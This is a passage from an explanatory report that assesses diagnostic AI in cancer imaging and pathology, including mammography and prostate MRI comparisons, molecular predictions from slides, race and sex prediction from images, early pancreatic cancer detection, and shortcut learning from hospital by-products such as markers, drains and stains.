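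Hetairos comes closest to improving on the full diagnostic procedure in cases where part of that procedure fails. In 96 cases there was too little tissue for the methylation test, and Hetairos named the correct subtype in 76 of them (79%). The researchers could include only tumours that had been identified from other molecular evidence, so the figure may be lower for tumours that nobody could diagnose. In another 50 cases, methylation analysis alone was inconclusive, and doctors had then made the diagnosis from a combination of molecular tests. Hetairos was right in 27 of these.

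### Google's mammography system against NHS readers

The archive study by Kelly and colleagues used decisions that readers had made in the clinic, where they had the usual information and knew their decisions would affect real women. The researchers ran Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women and counted every cancer found within 39 months. They had chosen in advance to compare the AI with the first reader, and had set the AI's cut-off for each screening service using separate, older images.

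Under this wide reference standard, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. Out of every 10,000 women, about 173 had a cancer that counted under this standard. The AI flagged 93 of them, 18 more than the first reader. Of the other 9,827 women, the AI flagged 5.7% and the first reader 4.8%, so the AI raised 88 more false alarms.

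Before any human review, the AI raised about five extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found, while the first reader raised about six false alarms for each cancer she found. If a reader became more willing to recall women, her additional recalls would normally contain a smaller share of cancers than her usual ones. The AI's additional flags contained a slightly larger share, so it is probably better than the first reader at telling cancers from healthy tissue, not just less strict.

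Kelly and colleagues also found that the AI was more sensitive than the second reader and the consensus decision after arbitration. For invasive cancers alone, its sensitivity was 54%, against 43% for the first reader and 46% for both the second reader and the consensus. In each comparison, the AI's specificity was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin chosen beforehand.

That margin was five percentage points, which is generous for a screening programme. Five points of specificity amount to about 490 false alarms per 10,000 women, more than the first reader's entire total. A system could have nearly doubled the number of false alarms and still passed. The programme's own recall and detection rates make it possible to put the comparison in numbers of women:

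| Per 10,000 women | First reader | AI alone | Whole NHS procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged or recalled | 547 | 653 | 400 |
| Of these, with cancer | 75 | 93 | 80 |
| Of these, without cancer | 472 | 560 | 320 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 14% | 20% |

Compared with the whole procedure, the AI alone would find about 13 more cancers but recall about 240 more healthy women, or about 18 for each extra cancer, so it is not clearly better.

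The fairer test gives the AI's flags the same review that human flags get, since nobody proposes to let the AI recall women by itself. Google's companion study did this with real arbitration panels. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports that the combined procedure was no worse than two human readers, which is a weaker result than the AI's lead over single readers.

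The averages also don't show that the AI and the NHS readers differed in which women with cancer they flagged. The AI flagged about a quarter of the women whose cancers the NHS diagnosed only between screens or at the next round, roughly 280 women in all. But it passed about 76 of the 876 women whose cancers the NHS had found at the first screen. These women would have been worse off with the AI alone, even if it found more cancers overall.

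Some of the 280 flags also marked the wrong spot. The human readers had not digitally marked the spots they suspected, so the study cannot show how often they too flagged the right case because of the wrong spot.

Earlier images seem to have greatly affected how well the human readers did against the AI. Readers normally compare a new mammogram with the woman's previous ones, while Google's system sees only the four current views. At a woman's first screen, both have the same images. Among the 16,104 women at that stage, the first reader flagged 11.8%, the consensus recalled 8.5% and the AI flagged 7.1%. The AI also found slightly more cancers than the first reader (10.0 per 1,000 against 9.2), although chance could explain that difference. Among returning women, the AI still found the most cancers, but it also flagged the most women. The most likely reason for the extra flags is that the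 human readers could dismiss a suspicious area that had looked the same three years before. Withholding earlier images from the readers would have made the AI look better than it did in this study.

### Prostate cancer on MRI

A 2021 review of early research on AI for prostate MRI, *Artificial Intelligence Compared to Radiologists for the Initial Diagnosis of Prostate Cancer*, concluded that flawed designs and small groups of patients, mostly from single hospitals, left too little evidence to support using AI in the clinic.

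Saha and Bosma's *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* reports a much larger study. The researchers trained and tuned an AI on 9,207 examinations and tested it on 1,000 more. They also asked 62 radiologists from 20 countries to read 400 of the test examinations. The AI and the radiologists looked for clinically significant cancer, meaning a tumour whose cells look abnormal enough under the microscope to be in grade group 2 or higher. Radiologists rate suspicious areas from 1 to 5 on a scale called PI-RADS, and a score of 3 or more usually leads to a biopsy.

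The review *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* reports that, on those 400 examinations, the AI had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists together had 0.86. At a PI-RADS score of 3 or more, the average radiologist had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 57.7%, which means about 113 false alarms among the 267 men without significant cancer. UroToday's *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025) reports that the AI produced half as many false alarms when its cut-off was set to give the same sensitivity. The AI clearly outperformed the average radiologist, and the reduction in false alarms would spare many men a biopsy.

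The researchers then compared the AI with the original hospital readings of all 1,000 test examinations. At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, the AI no longer had an advantage, with a specificity of 68.9% compared with 69.0% for the hospital readings.

The radiologists who made the original readings knew the patient's history, could consult colleagues and discussed cases in multidisciplinary meetings. They also worked at specialist centres and knew their own scanners, while the 62 study readers came from 45 centres with very varied practices. It is unclear how much each of these factors helped. The 400 examinations were also only part of the 1,000, so the two human scores are not perfectly comparable. Still, the AI did better than the average radiologist under study conditions and about as well as the hospital procedure, so it would be misleading to report only the first result.

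It is unclear whether the second comparison established non-inferiority. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* describes it as "not confirmed". But Saha and Bosma give the lower limit for the difference in specificity as −0.04, which is within their margin of −0.05 and should establish non-inferiority. Either way, the measured difference was 0.1 percentage points.

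### The newest prostate study, and why it measures agreement

PI-CAI used hospitals in only two countries, so the same group tested a successor more widely. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), the plan for this study, describes a single, faster model trained on 18,371 examinations from 14 countries. The test patients came from three earlier trials. PRIME enrolled men referred for diagnosis in 11 countries, while STHLM3-MRI in Stockholm and IP1-PROSTAGRAM in London were screening trials.

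Few of the men with clear scans had a biopsy. For about a third of the PRIME patients and two thirds of the Stockholm patients, the reference standard for "no cancer" was the agreement of at least two expert radiologists. If the AI flagged a tumour that those radiologists had missed, this would count as a false positive. Saha and colleagues therefore chose as their main measure whether the AI agreed with the standard-of-care diagnosis about as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, rather than accuracy.

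They estimated the radiologist's figure from the 62 PI-CAI readers. At a PI-RADS score of 3 or more, those readers had agreed with the final diagnosis in 89.5% of men with significant cancer and 58.1% of the others. About 30% of the PRIME patients had significant cancer, which gives

0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1% = 67.5%.

The AI would pass if its agreement was clearly above 62.5%, five points below the comparison figure of 67.5%. For the two screening trials, the researchers used the stricter PI-RADS cut-off of 4.

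The results came out in October 2026 under the name SCARLET-1. The summary *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the AI passed in all three groups, with AUCs of 0.86 for PRIME, 0.89 for Stockholm and 0.84 for London. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) gives an AUC of 89%, which matches the Stockholm figure, the highest of the three.

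| Test group | Share with significant cancer | Agreement needed to pass | AI's agreement | Agreement if a program flagged nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 30% | 62.5% | 83.0% | 70% |
| STHLM3-MRI | 17% | 69.6% | 87.9% | 83% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 4% | 68.0% | 87.7% | 96% |

This measure has a serious weakness. The last column, calculated from the shares in the plan, shows that a program that declared every man free of significant cancer would have passed in all three groups. In London it would have beaten the AI, because 96% of the men there had no significant cancer. Such a program would be worthless, with an AUC of 0.5. The AI's AUCs are far better evidence that it can detect cancer than the official result of "interchangeability" with a radiologist, although an AUC alone doesn't show whether the AI outperforms human readers.

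The readers and the AI also had different kinds of cut-off. The PI-CAI readers had used a cautious one that catches most cancers but raises many false alarms, which limits how often they can agree with the final diagnosis when most men are healthy. For the AI, the plan used the cut-off that maximizes Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Saha and colleagues simulated the effect of changing the cut-off for an AI with an AUC of 0.85. With the radiologists' specificity, it agreed with the true diagnosis in 67.0% of cases and caught 90% of the cancers. At the Youden cut-off, the same AI agreed in 77.2% of cases but caught only 75% of the cancers.

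Researchers also need to know which patients have the disease before they can calculate Youden's index. If they calculate it on the test cases, they fit the cut-off to chance features of that group. Saha and colleagues fixed the rule in advance, which stops researchers from trying several rules and reporting the one with the best results, but doesn't guarantee that the cut-off would work equally well on new patients. The thresholds in the NHS study are more trustworthy in this respect because they came from earlier images. Saha and colleagues advise hospitals to choose a cut-off that suits their own patients and capacity, rather than use the Youden cut-off for patient care.

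Performance also varied widely between hospitals, despite the good averages. Yesil reports that the AUC was below 0.80 at 28% of the sites and fell from 0.88 on the best images to 0.78 on poor ones.

### How the choice of patients favours one side

A useless method can look accurate when too many people in the test group have the disease. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* compared commercial software with routine readings in 959 men, 86.5% of whom had significant cancer. The radiologists were right in 85.9% of cases and the AI in 84.0%, but calling every man positive would have been right in 86.5%. The AI's positive predictive value, the share of its positive results that were correct, was 90.3%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would drop to about 6% in a group like the London one, where 4% had significant cancer.

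How these men were selected probably also affected the comparison. They had all had a biopsy, which doctors are less likely to order after a clear scan. The study would therefore have left out many healthy men whose scans radiologists had correctly read as clear, but included those they had wrongly suspected. That would help to explain why the radiologists' specificity was only 20.9%, and it may have made the AI, at 37.2%, look better by comparison. The radiologists' AUC was 0.76 and the AI's was 0.74, a difference that could be due to chance.

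Researchers can avoid this problem by including men who had no biopsy and assuming that they were free of cancer, but then the bias favours the radiologists. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* did this with 252 patients from six British sites and reported an AUC of 0.91 for the AI and 0.95 for the radiologists. Any tumour that a radiologist had missed in one of the unbiopsied men therefore counted in the radiologist's favour. An earlier conference abstract in *Proceedings of the 22nd International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting* (2023), apparently on the same patients, attributes the radiologists' 99% sensitivity to "the assumed ground truth". The radiologists' lead in this study may be partly or wholly an artefact of this assumption.

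The AI's defenders could use the same argument to excuse any poor result, so it needs checking against biopsies or follow-up. In PI-CAI and the NHS mammography study, researchers checked what later happened to patients with negative scans, which is the main reason to trust those two comparisons more than the others. Both studies were still retrospective. MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026) describes PARADIGM, a trial led by University College London that will compare AI with expert radiologists on the same men as they come in for diagnosis.

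## Checking patterns that no human reader can see

The senior readers in GEMINI could check one of Mia's flags by looking at the outlined area and comparing it with an earlier mammogram. That doesn't work when an AI responds to something nobody can see. Suppose a system predicts a mutation from a slide, and a pathologist looks again and finds no sign of it. That doesn't tell her whether the system is right, because she couldn't see the mutation even if it were there. A coloured map of the pixels that most influenced the result may not help either. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that most uses of such maps assume that people can see the cue.

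The AI's findings therefore have to be confirmed with evidence from outside the image. Depending on what the AI predicts, that evidence may be a laboratory test, a fact in the patient's record or a diagnosis years later.

### Tumour genetics from stained slides

Some tumours have a faulty system for repairing DNA, so errors build up in short repeated stretches called microsatellites. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a 2026 review, this microsatellite instability (MSI) helps predict whether a patient will respond to immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the cancer. In bowel cancer, MSI can also be a sign of Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of several cancers. Laboratories normally detect MSI with DNA or antibody tests, but in 2019 Kather and colleagues showed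 that a neural network could predict it from ordinary stained slides.

*Deepath-MSI* (2025) presents a newer model, developed on 5,070 slides from seven groups of patients. At a cut-off chosen for 95% sensitivity, its specificity was 92% in the test set. In a real-world group, its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity was 91%. Other systems do worse on average. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of deep learning for MSI-H in colorectal cancer* (2025) gives a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% on internal test data, where systems usually do best.

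AI that predicts one molecular feature well may not predict another well, so each feature needs its own comparison with the laboratory test. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, rates the prediction of MSI and of mutations in the BRAF gene as good enough for clinical use, but not that of mutations in KRAS, NRAS or PIK3CA.

Experts can partly see some of these patterns. *AI-Powered Histology for Molecular Profiling in Brain Tumors* (Sakaguchi, Yoshizawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicted mutations in the IDH genes from brain-tumour slides with an AUC of 0.88. Expert neuropathologists reached 0.90 on the same task, and combining the two gave 0.92. The paper also describes the team's own system, GLISP, which classified 66% of 108 gliomas correctly, against an average of 62% for pathologists. It reports this difference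 as statistically significant, but GLISP's confidence interval runs from 56% to 74%, which includes the pathologists' average, so the study gives little reason to think that GLISP detects more than they do.

A laboratory test is the most useful kind of outside check because it can settle the question for the patient concerned before treatment starts.

### Using AI to decide who gets the laboratory test

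Developers mostly propose these systems as a first filter. The AI reads every slide, and the laboratory tests only the patients it flags. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 15% of whom have the marker, and uses a system with 96% sensitivity and 60% specificity.

| | Marker present | Marker absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so the laboratory tests them | 144 | 340 | 484 |
| Not flagged, so they skip the test | 6 | 510 | 516 |
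| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The 340 false alarms do little harm, because the laboratory test corrects them and those patients would have had it anyway without the filter. The six missed patients skip the test, so it can't correct those errors. A filter therefore needs a cut-off with high sensitivity, even if its specificity looks poor. With the pooled figures from the meta-analysis, 749 of the 1,000 patients would skip the test, including 18 with the marker. With the figures for Deepath-MSI, 781 would skip it, including seven or eight with the marker.

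For someone who skips the test, the chance of having the marker falls from 15% to about 1.2% (6 in 516). Deciding whether that is low enough requires a value judgment, because the hospital avoids 516 tests, but six patients may miss out on a drug that would have worked, and their relatives may not learn that they carry an inherited risk.

The answer also depends on what the hospital does now. If it tests everyone, adding the filter would mean missing six patients with the marker. If it can afford only 484 tests and chooses patients at random, it will find about 73 of the 150 with the marker. Using the filter to choose whom to test would raise that to 144.

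The people who answer for the whole service, including the cancer doctors and whoever pays for the tests, should decide this, rather than the developer through a default setting or a pathologist working through the day's slides. Patients should also have a say because they are the ones harmed by the misses. A doctor should still be able to order the test for an unflagged patient with a strong family history. The pathology report should label a negative result as a prediction, so that nobody later mistakes it for a laboratory finding. Unless the hospital tests some of the 516 patients who would otherwise go untested, it would not notice if the system were missing 20 patients instead of six.

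### Sex from retinal photographs

An AI's prediction of a patient's sex or race is easy to check against the patient's record. Because the record already contains the answer, the prediction has no obvious medical use, but researchers have tried hard to find out what in the images these systems use to make it.

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists knew of no feature that would make this possible. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues came close to it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), with an AUC of 0.93 according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches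 in ophthalmology*. Their model identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs from the same source as its training data and 78.6% of photographs from elsewhere.

*Futuristic Variations and Analysis in Fundus Images Corresponding to Biological Traits* (2023) lists candidate cues proposed in earlier work, including the angles of the blood vessels and the path of the arteries. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers altered photographs so that a network would rate them as more male or more female. The photographs altered to be more male gained thicker vessels and a sharper edge around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

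In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues trained an image generator to change one feature at a time, and a panel of specialists examined the results. Making the vessels behind the retina more visible raised the predicted probability that the person was male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite, and the panel suspected that the men and women in this dataset differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in 2026, still describes the features behind such predictions as elusive.

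### Self-reported race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than biological category. In tests at other hospitals, the networks had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 for chest X-rays and up to 0.90 for chest CT. Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

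Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue. They tested whether other patient information could predict race without the image, and they removed or degraded parts of the X-rays to see whether the prediction failed.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Complete chest X-rays, same hospital | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
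| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-rays with the most influential regions covered | 0.67 or more |

A high-pass filter removes broad shapes from an image and keeps fine edges and texture. The networks still predicted race well from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Cropping didn't isolate the cue either, since the networks were usually almost as accurate with only one ninth of the image. Models trained on images from a single hospital or one type of scanner could also predict race.

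These experiments ruled out several simple explanations, but the researchers could not confirm that clipping bright areas had removed all the bone. When they trained a model on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group, the AUC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the labels suggest, although balancing the groups may also have left fewer images for training.

Later studies found parts of an answer. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues reduced each image to the share of pixels at each shade of grey. A model could still predict race, with an AUC of 0.77. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traces some of the signal to the settings used to take and process the images. The image generator used by Lang and colleagues pointed to more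 prominent bones, smaller upper lungs and the position of the collarbone. The panel thought the lung and collarbone features were probably by-products of who gets scanned and how. The collarbone effect was the opposite of what the panel expected.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can predict race by recognizing another trait that correlates with it. The researchers' models predicted race poorly from heart ultrasound, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71 at a second hospital. The researchers then built training sets with increasing proportions of men among the white patients and women among the others. The AUC for race rose towards 0.84, the figure for predicting sex itself, because a model that recognized sex could now use it to guess race. The demonstration is convincing, but it doesn't explain the X-ray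 results, where age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUC of only 0.65.

*RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. That is probably right, but nobody has yet assembled a set of known cues that predicts race as accurately as the original models. The ability to recognize race also doesn't prove that a diagnostic system relies on it. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), Sutariya and Petersen measured how much racial information remained in models trained only to diagnose disease. The AUC for race was about 0.62 on outside data, and cropping the images to the lungs lowered it to 0.59 with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

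### Cancer that nobody has diagnosed yet

Breast cancer risk models use a mammogram with no visible cancer to estimate how likely a woman is to develop the disease in the next few years. Researchers can check such a prediction only by waiting to see whether she does, as Kelly and colleagues did when they counted interval cancers among the women Google's system had flagged.

Pancreatic cancer is an obvious target for the same approach because doctors usually find it too late to cure it. *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer* describes a 2022 study in which the best model correctly classified 95% of CT scans taken before diagnosis and 90% of scans from comparison patients. In April 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published results for REDMOD, a newer system that analyses the texture of the pancreas on scans. According to the Mayo Clinic, radiologists had originally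 read these scans as normal. HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) reports that the researchers trained REDMOD on 969 patients and tested it on 493 others, 63 of whom were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer.

REDMOD flagged 73% of those cancers, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Two abdominal radiologists, each three years out of residency, found 38.9% on the same scans (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). More than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD found 68% and the radiologists found 23%, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*. The radiologists' score suggests that some of the scans contained visible signs, although readers who know they are in a cancer study may flag more scans than they would at work.

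The false alarms are a bigger problem. REDMOD's specificity was 81.3% in the internal validation group and 87.5% in the external one. About 13% of the test patients went on to have pancreatic cancer, a far higher share than among people who have an abdominal scan for some other reason. If one in 1,000 people scanned for other reasons were going to develop it, 100,000 of them would include 100 future cancer patients. At the higher specificity, REDMOD would flag 73 of those patients and about 12,500 people without cancer, so only one flag in 172 would be correct. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that PANDA, an AI system that looks for pancreatic tumours already present on a scan, had a specificity of 99.9% in 20,530 consecutive patients. At that rate, it would raise about 100 false alarms in 100,000 people.

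Following patients over time can show that the system's flags predict cancer without showing what it detected. In the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*, Mayo Clinic radiologist Ajit Goenka says the disease produces "a detectable signal on CT scans well before a mass becomes visible". The signal might come from an early tumour, or from a damaged pancreas that is more likely to develop one. The difference matters for treatment, because surgeons can remove a tumour but would hesitate to remove an organ only because it is at risk.

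Some of the change may be measurable. *Accelerated Pancreatic Volume Loss as a Potential Pre-Diagnostic Imaging Biomarker* (2026) compares 40 people who later developed pancreatic cancer with 61 who did not. The pancreas shrank faster in the first group, and the difference was detectable more than a year before diagnosis. The study is small and doesn't establish the cause, but a radiologist could measure shrinkage without relying on REDMOD. It is unclear whether REDMOD responds to it.

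Even good follow-up evidence arrives too late to help the patient it concerns. A doctor can learn from it how often such flags have been right in the past, but not whether today's flag is right. A clear scan a year later wouldn't prove the flag wrong either.

### What can be claimed without an outside check

Sometimes there is no outside evidence, for example when an AI sorts tumours into a group that no laboratory test recognizes. Researchers can then claim that the system sorts images consistently, and perhaps that the groups differ in some measured way. REDMOD gave the same result on 90% to 92% of repeat scans, which suggests it is stable. But a stable system can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high. Agreement between two AI systems adds little evidence if both learned from the same images or labels.

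A new group of this kind is a hypothesis until someone shows that its members differ from other patients in their DNA, their response to treatment or their survival. Doctors should not present it to a patient as a diagnosis.

The situation is better when a test exists but a particular patient can't have it. A doctor whose patient has too little tissue for methylation analysis can cite Hetairos's record in such cases, but she must assume that her patient resembles those Jin and colleagues studied.

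### Whether an unexplained pattern may guide treatment

People who would allow doctors to act on unexplained predictions often point to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation, and they still don't fully understand how lithium steadies mood. They used both because patients got better. On this view, doctors should ask whether a prediction is reliable and whether acting on it helps patients, and an explanation is useful but not required.

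A good explanation doesn't guarantee that a conclusion is right either. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats because they reasonably believed those heartbeats could kill them. A randomized trial then found that the drugs increased deaths. Specialists can't always explain their own judgments, but few patients would refuse an experienced pathologist's diagnosis for that reason.

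Opponents reply that an AI system is unlike a drug. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas an AI's input changes with the scanner, the stain and the patients. Nobody can predict which of these changes will make the system fail without knowing which feature it uses. Lang and colleagues found an example in a model that predicts low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outside of the eye. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted risk, probably because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. Blood tests could confirm that such a model was accurate in one city, but it might fail in another where fewer women wear make-up.

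The evidence is also usually weaker than for a drug. Drug trials compare what happens to patients who do and don't get the treatment, while most studies in this field compare an AI's output with a label in old records. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* found no study showing that using AI on pancreatic scans leads to earlier diagnosis or longer survival.

The drug comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands an explanation first. But an unexplained system still needs the kind of testing that made those drugs acceptable, and probably more of it, in more places, because doctors can't predict where the system will fail. How much is enough depends on what the doctor would do with the result and what other evidence is available. Doctors can safely use an MSI prediction to decide who gets a laboratory test first, but they have no good reason to start immunotherapy on the prediction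 alone when the laboratory could confirm it. A REDMOD flag might justify another scan if a trial shows that this helps, but it could not justify surgery. The case for acting on an unexplained result is strongest when no tissue is left for testing and the alternative is a specialist's opinion of the same slide. Refusing to use Hetairos then would leave the doctor with weaker evidence, though she should tell the patient that it was wrong in about one in five such cases.

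## Checking that the AI responds to the disease and not to a by-product

The eyeliner that changed the output of Lang and colleagues' anaemia model is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Most known shortcuts in medical images are by-products of how a hospital makes the image or treats the patient, such as noise from a particular scanner or a chest tube. A system that depends on a shortcut can score well in the hospitals that supplied its data but fail in others, and it can also fail in the same hospitals on patients whose images lack the by-product.

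### How training produces a shortcut

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays to a training set. Hospital A is a referral centre where 40% of the patients have the disease. Hospital B mostly screens healthy people, and 4% of its patients have the disease. Hospital A's X-rays show a small letter in one corner.

Training reduces the program's average error. A common measure of the error on one image is −ln(p), where p is the probability the program gave to the correct answer. If the program doesn't use the images, its lowest possible average error is 0.53, which it gets by giving every patient the overall rate of 22%. If it learns to recognize the letter, it can give A's patients 40% and B's patients 4%. This lowers the error by a fifth, to 0.42, even though the program has learned nothing about the disease. A letter that always looks the same is also easier to recognize than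 an early tumour, so the program will often learn it first.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 400 | 40 | 440 |
| Patients without it | 600 | 960 | 1,560 |
| AUC of a program that recognizes only the hospital | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The pooled AUC compares every ill patient with every healthy one, or 440 × 1,560 = 686,400 pairs. In 384,000 of them (400 × 960), the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the program ranks them correctly. In 24,000 it ranks them the wrong way round. In the other 278,400, both patients come from the same hospital and tie, and each tied pair counts as half. The pooled AUC is therefore (384,000 + 139,200) / 686,400 = 0.76.

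The program's probabilities would still be perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the patients with a score of 0.40 have the disease. Testing it on new images from A and B would not reveal the problem, because each hospital's letter and disease rate would be the same as before. Real systems usually combine a shortcut with some genuine evidence of disease, so their AUC within each hospital tends to be lower than the pooled AUC but still above 0.50.

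### The classic cases

In 2018 Zech and colleagues found much the same problem in networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The hospitals that supplied the images had very different rates of pneumonia, and a network could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that staff place in the picture. The networks often did worse on images from hospitals outside the training data.

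Chest drains are a more troubling case because they occur in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by putting a tube in the chest to let the air out, so an X-ray with a drain often comes from a patient they have already diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on a network with an AUC of 0.94 for images with drains and 0.77 for images of patients without drains, who most need the diagnosis.

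Diagnostic models have also relied on the ink doctors use to mark skin lesions, as Achara and colleagues note in their review of known shortcuts. Dermatologists tend to mark the moles that worry them, so a network can use the ink to detect a dermatologist's suspicion.

Early in the pandemic, developers built many systems to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes how DeGrave and colleagues examined a widely used dataset in 2021. Almost all the COVID-19 images came from a single source, while the others came from different hospitals and earlier or later periods. Models trained on this dataset relied on left-right markers, annotations and patterns at the image border. When DeGrave and colleagues dealt with one of these cues, a model could rely on another cue instead.

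Tumour slides have similar problems that are harder to see. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and developers often correct the colours to make slides from different hospitals look alike. Howard and colleagues showed in 2021 that traces of the hospital can remain after this correction and bias a network's predictions.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Larger models and larger datasets have not made the problem go away, but the recent studies are less one-sided than the classic cases.

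Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They left its image network unchanged and trained small classifiers on the features from its successive layers. For pneumothorax in a large American dataset, the final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier work. This doesn't show that MedCLIP ignores drains. Everyone in the drain group had one, including the people without a pneumothorax, so a drain couldn't help the classifier to separate ill from healthy patients within that group. The drain labels were also unreliable. Software had assigned them for the patients without a pneumothorax, and when the researchers looked at five of the images, three labelled "no drain" contained one.

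Their Spanish dataset gives clearer signs of a shortcut. Of its 82 test images with a pneumothorax, 78 came from Philips machines, while the images without one were split about equally between Philips and another manufacturer. With these counts, a program that recognized only the manufacturer would reach an AUC of 0.73. As in the example of the two hospitals, the classifier's AUC was higher for all the images together (0.875) than for either the Philips images (0.801) or the others (0.852). A classifier that relied partly on the manufacturer would produce this pattern, but only four of the images with a pneumothorax came from the other manufacturer's machines, which is too few to be sure.

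Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI*, looked for a shortcut in kidney biopsies and did not find one. They used 9,674 images of glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, from patients with lupus at three hospitals. Laboratories had coloured the tissue with four different stains. A network could recognize the stain almost perfectly, so a system that looked for active disease could have used it. To find out, the researchers trained a network to detect the disease and recognize the stain at the same time, and varied the weight on the stain task:

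total error = μ₁ × (error on the disease) + μ₂ × (error on the stain)

A positive μ₂ rewards the network for recognizing the stain, and a negative one penalizes it. If the network had relied on the stain, its accuracy at detecting the disease should have risen and fallen with μ₂, but it hardly changed. This is probably because each stain appeared on both kinds of tissue, so recognizing the stain didn't help. But the researchers split their images by slide, not by hospital, so the experiment doesn't show how well the system would work in a fourth hospital.

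Many pathology systems start from a foundation model, a large pretrained network such as Prov-GigaPath, which Hetairos uses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compares how strongly such models' features reflect the cancer type and the hospital. For each image, the researchers looked at the 50 images with the most similar features and calculated a robustness index, which is above 1 when cancer type influences similarity more than the hospital does. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, and all the models encoded the hospital to a large extent. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measures how tightly slides from the same centre cluster, and its results correlate with the robustness index. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), researchers retrain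 ten foundation models, including Prov-GigaPath, to weaken the hospital's influence.

A system built on such features could use the hospital's identity as a shortcut, but it may not. Hetairos's training slides all came from the Heidelberg collection, so recognizing Heidelberg could not have helped it tell one tumour type from another. Its 68% accuracy on outside collections is also far too high for a system that only recognized where a slide came from.

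### When the by-product is part of the tumour

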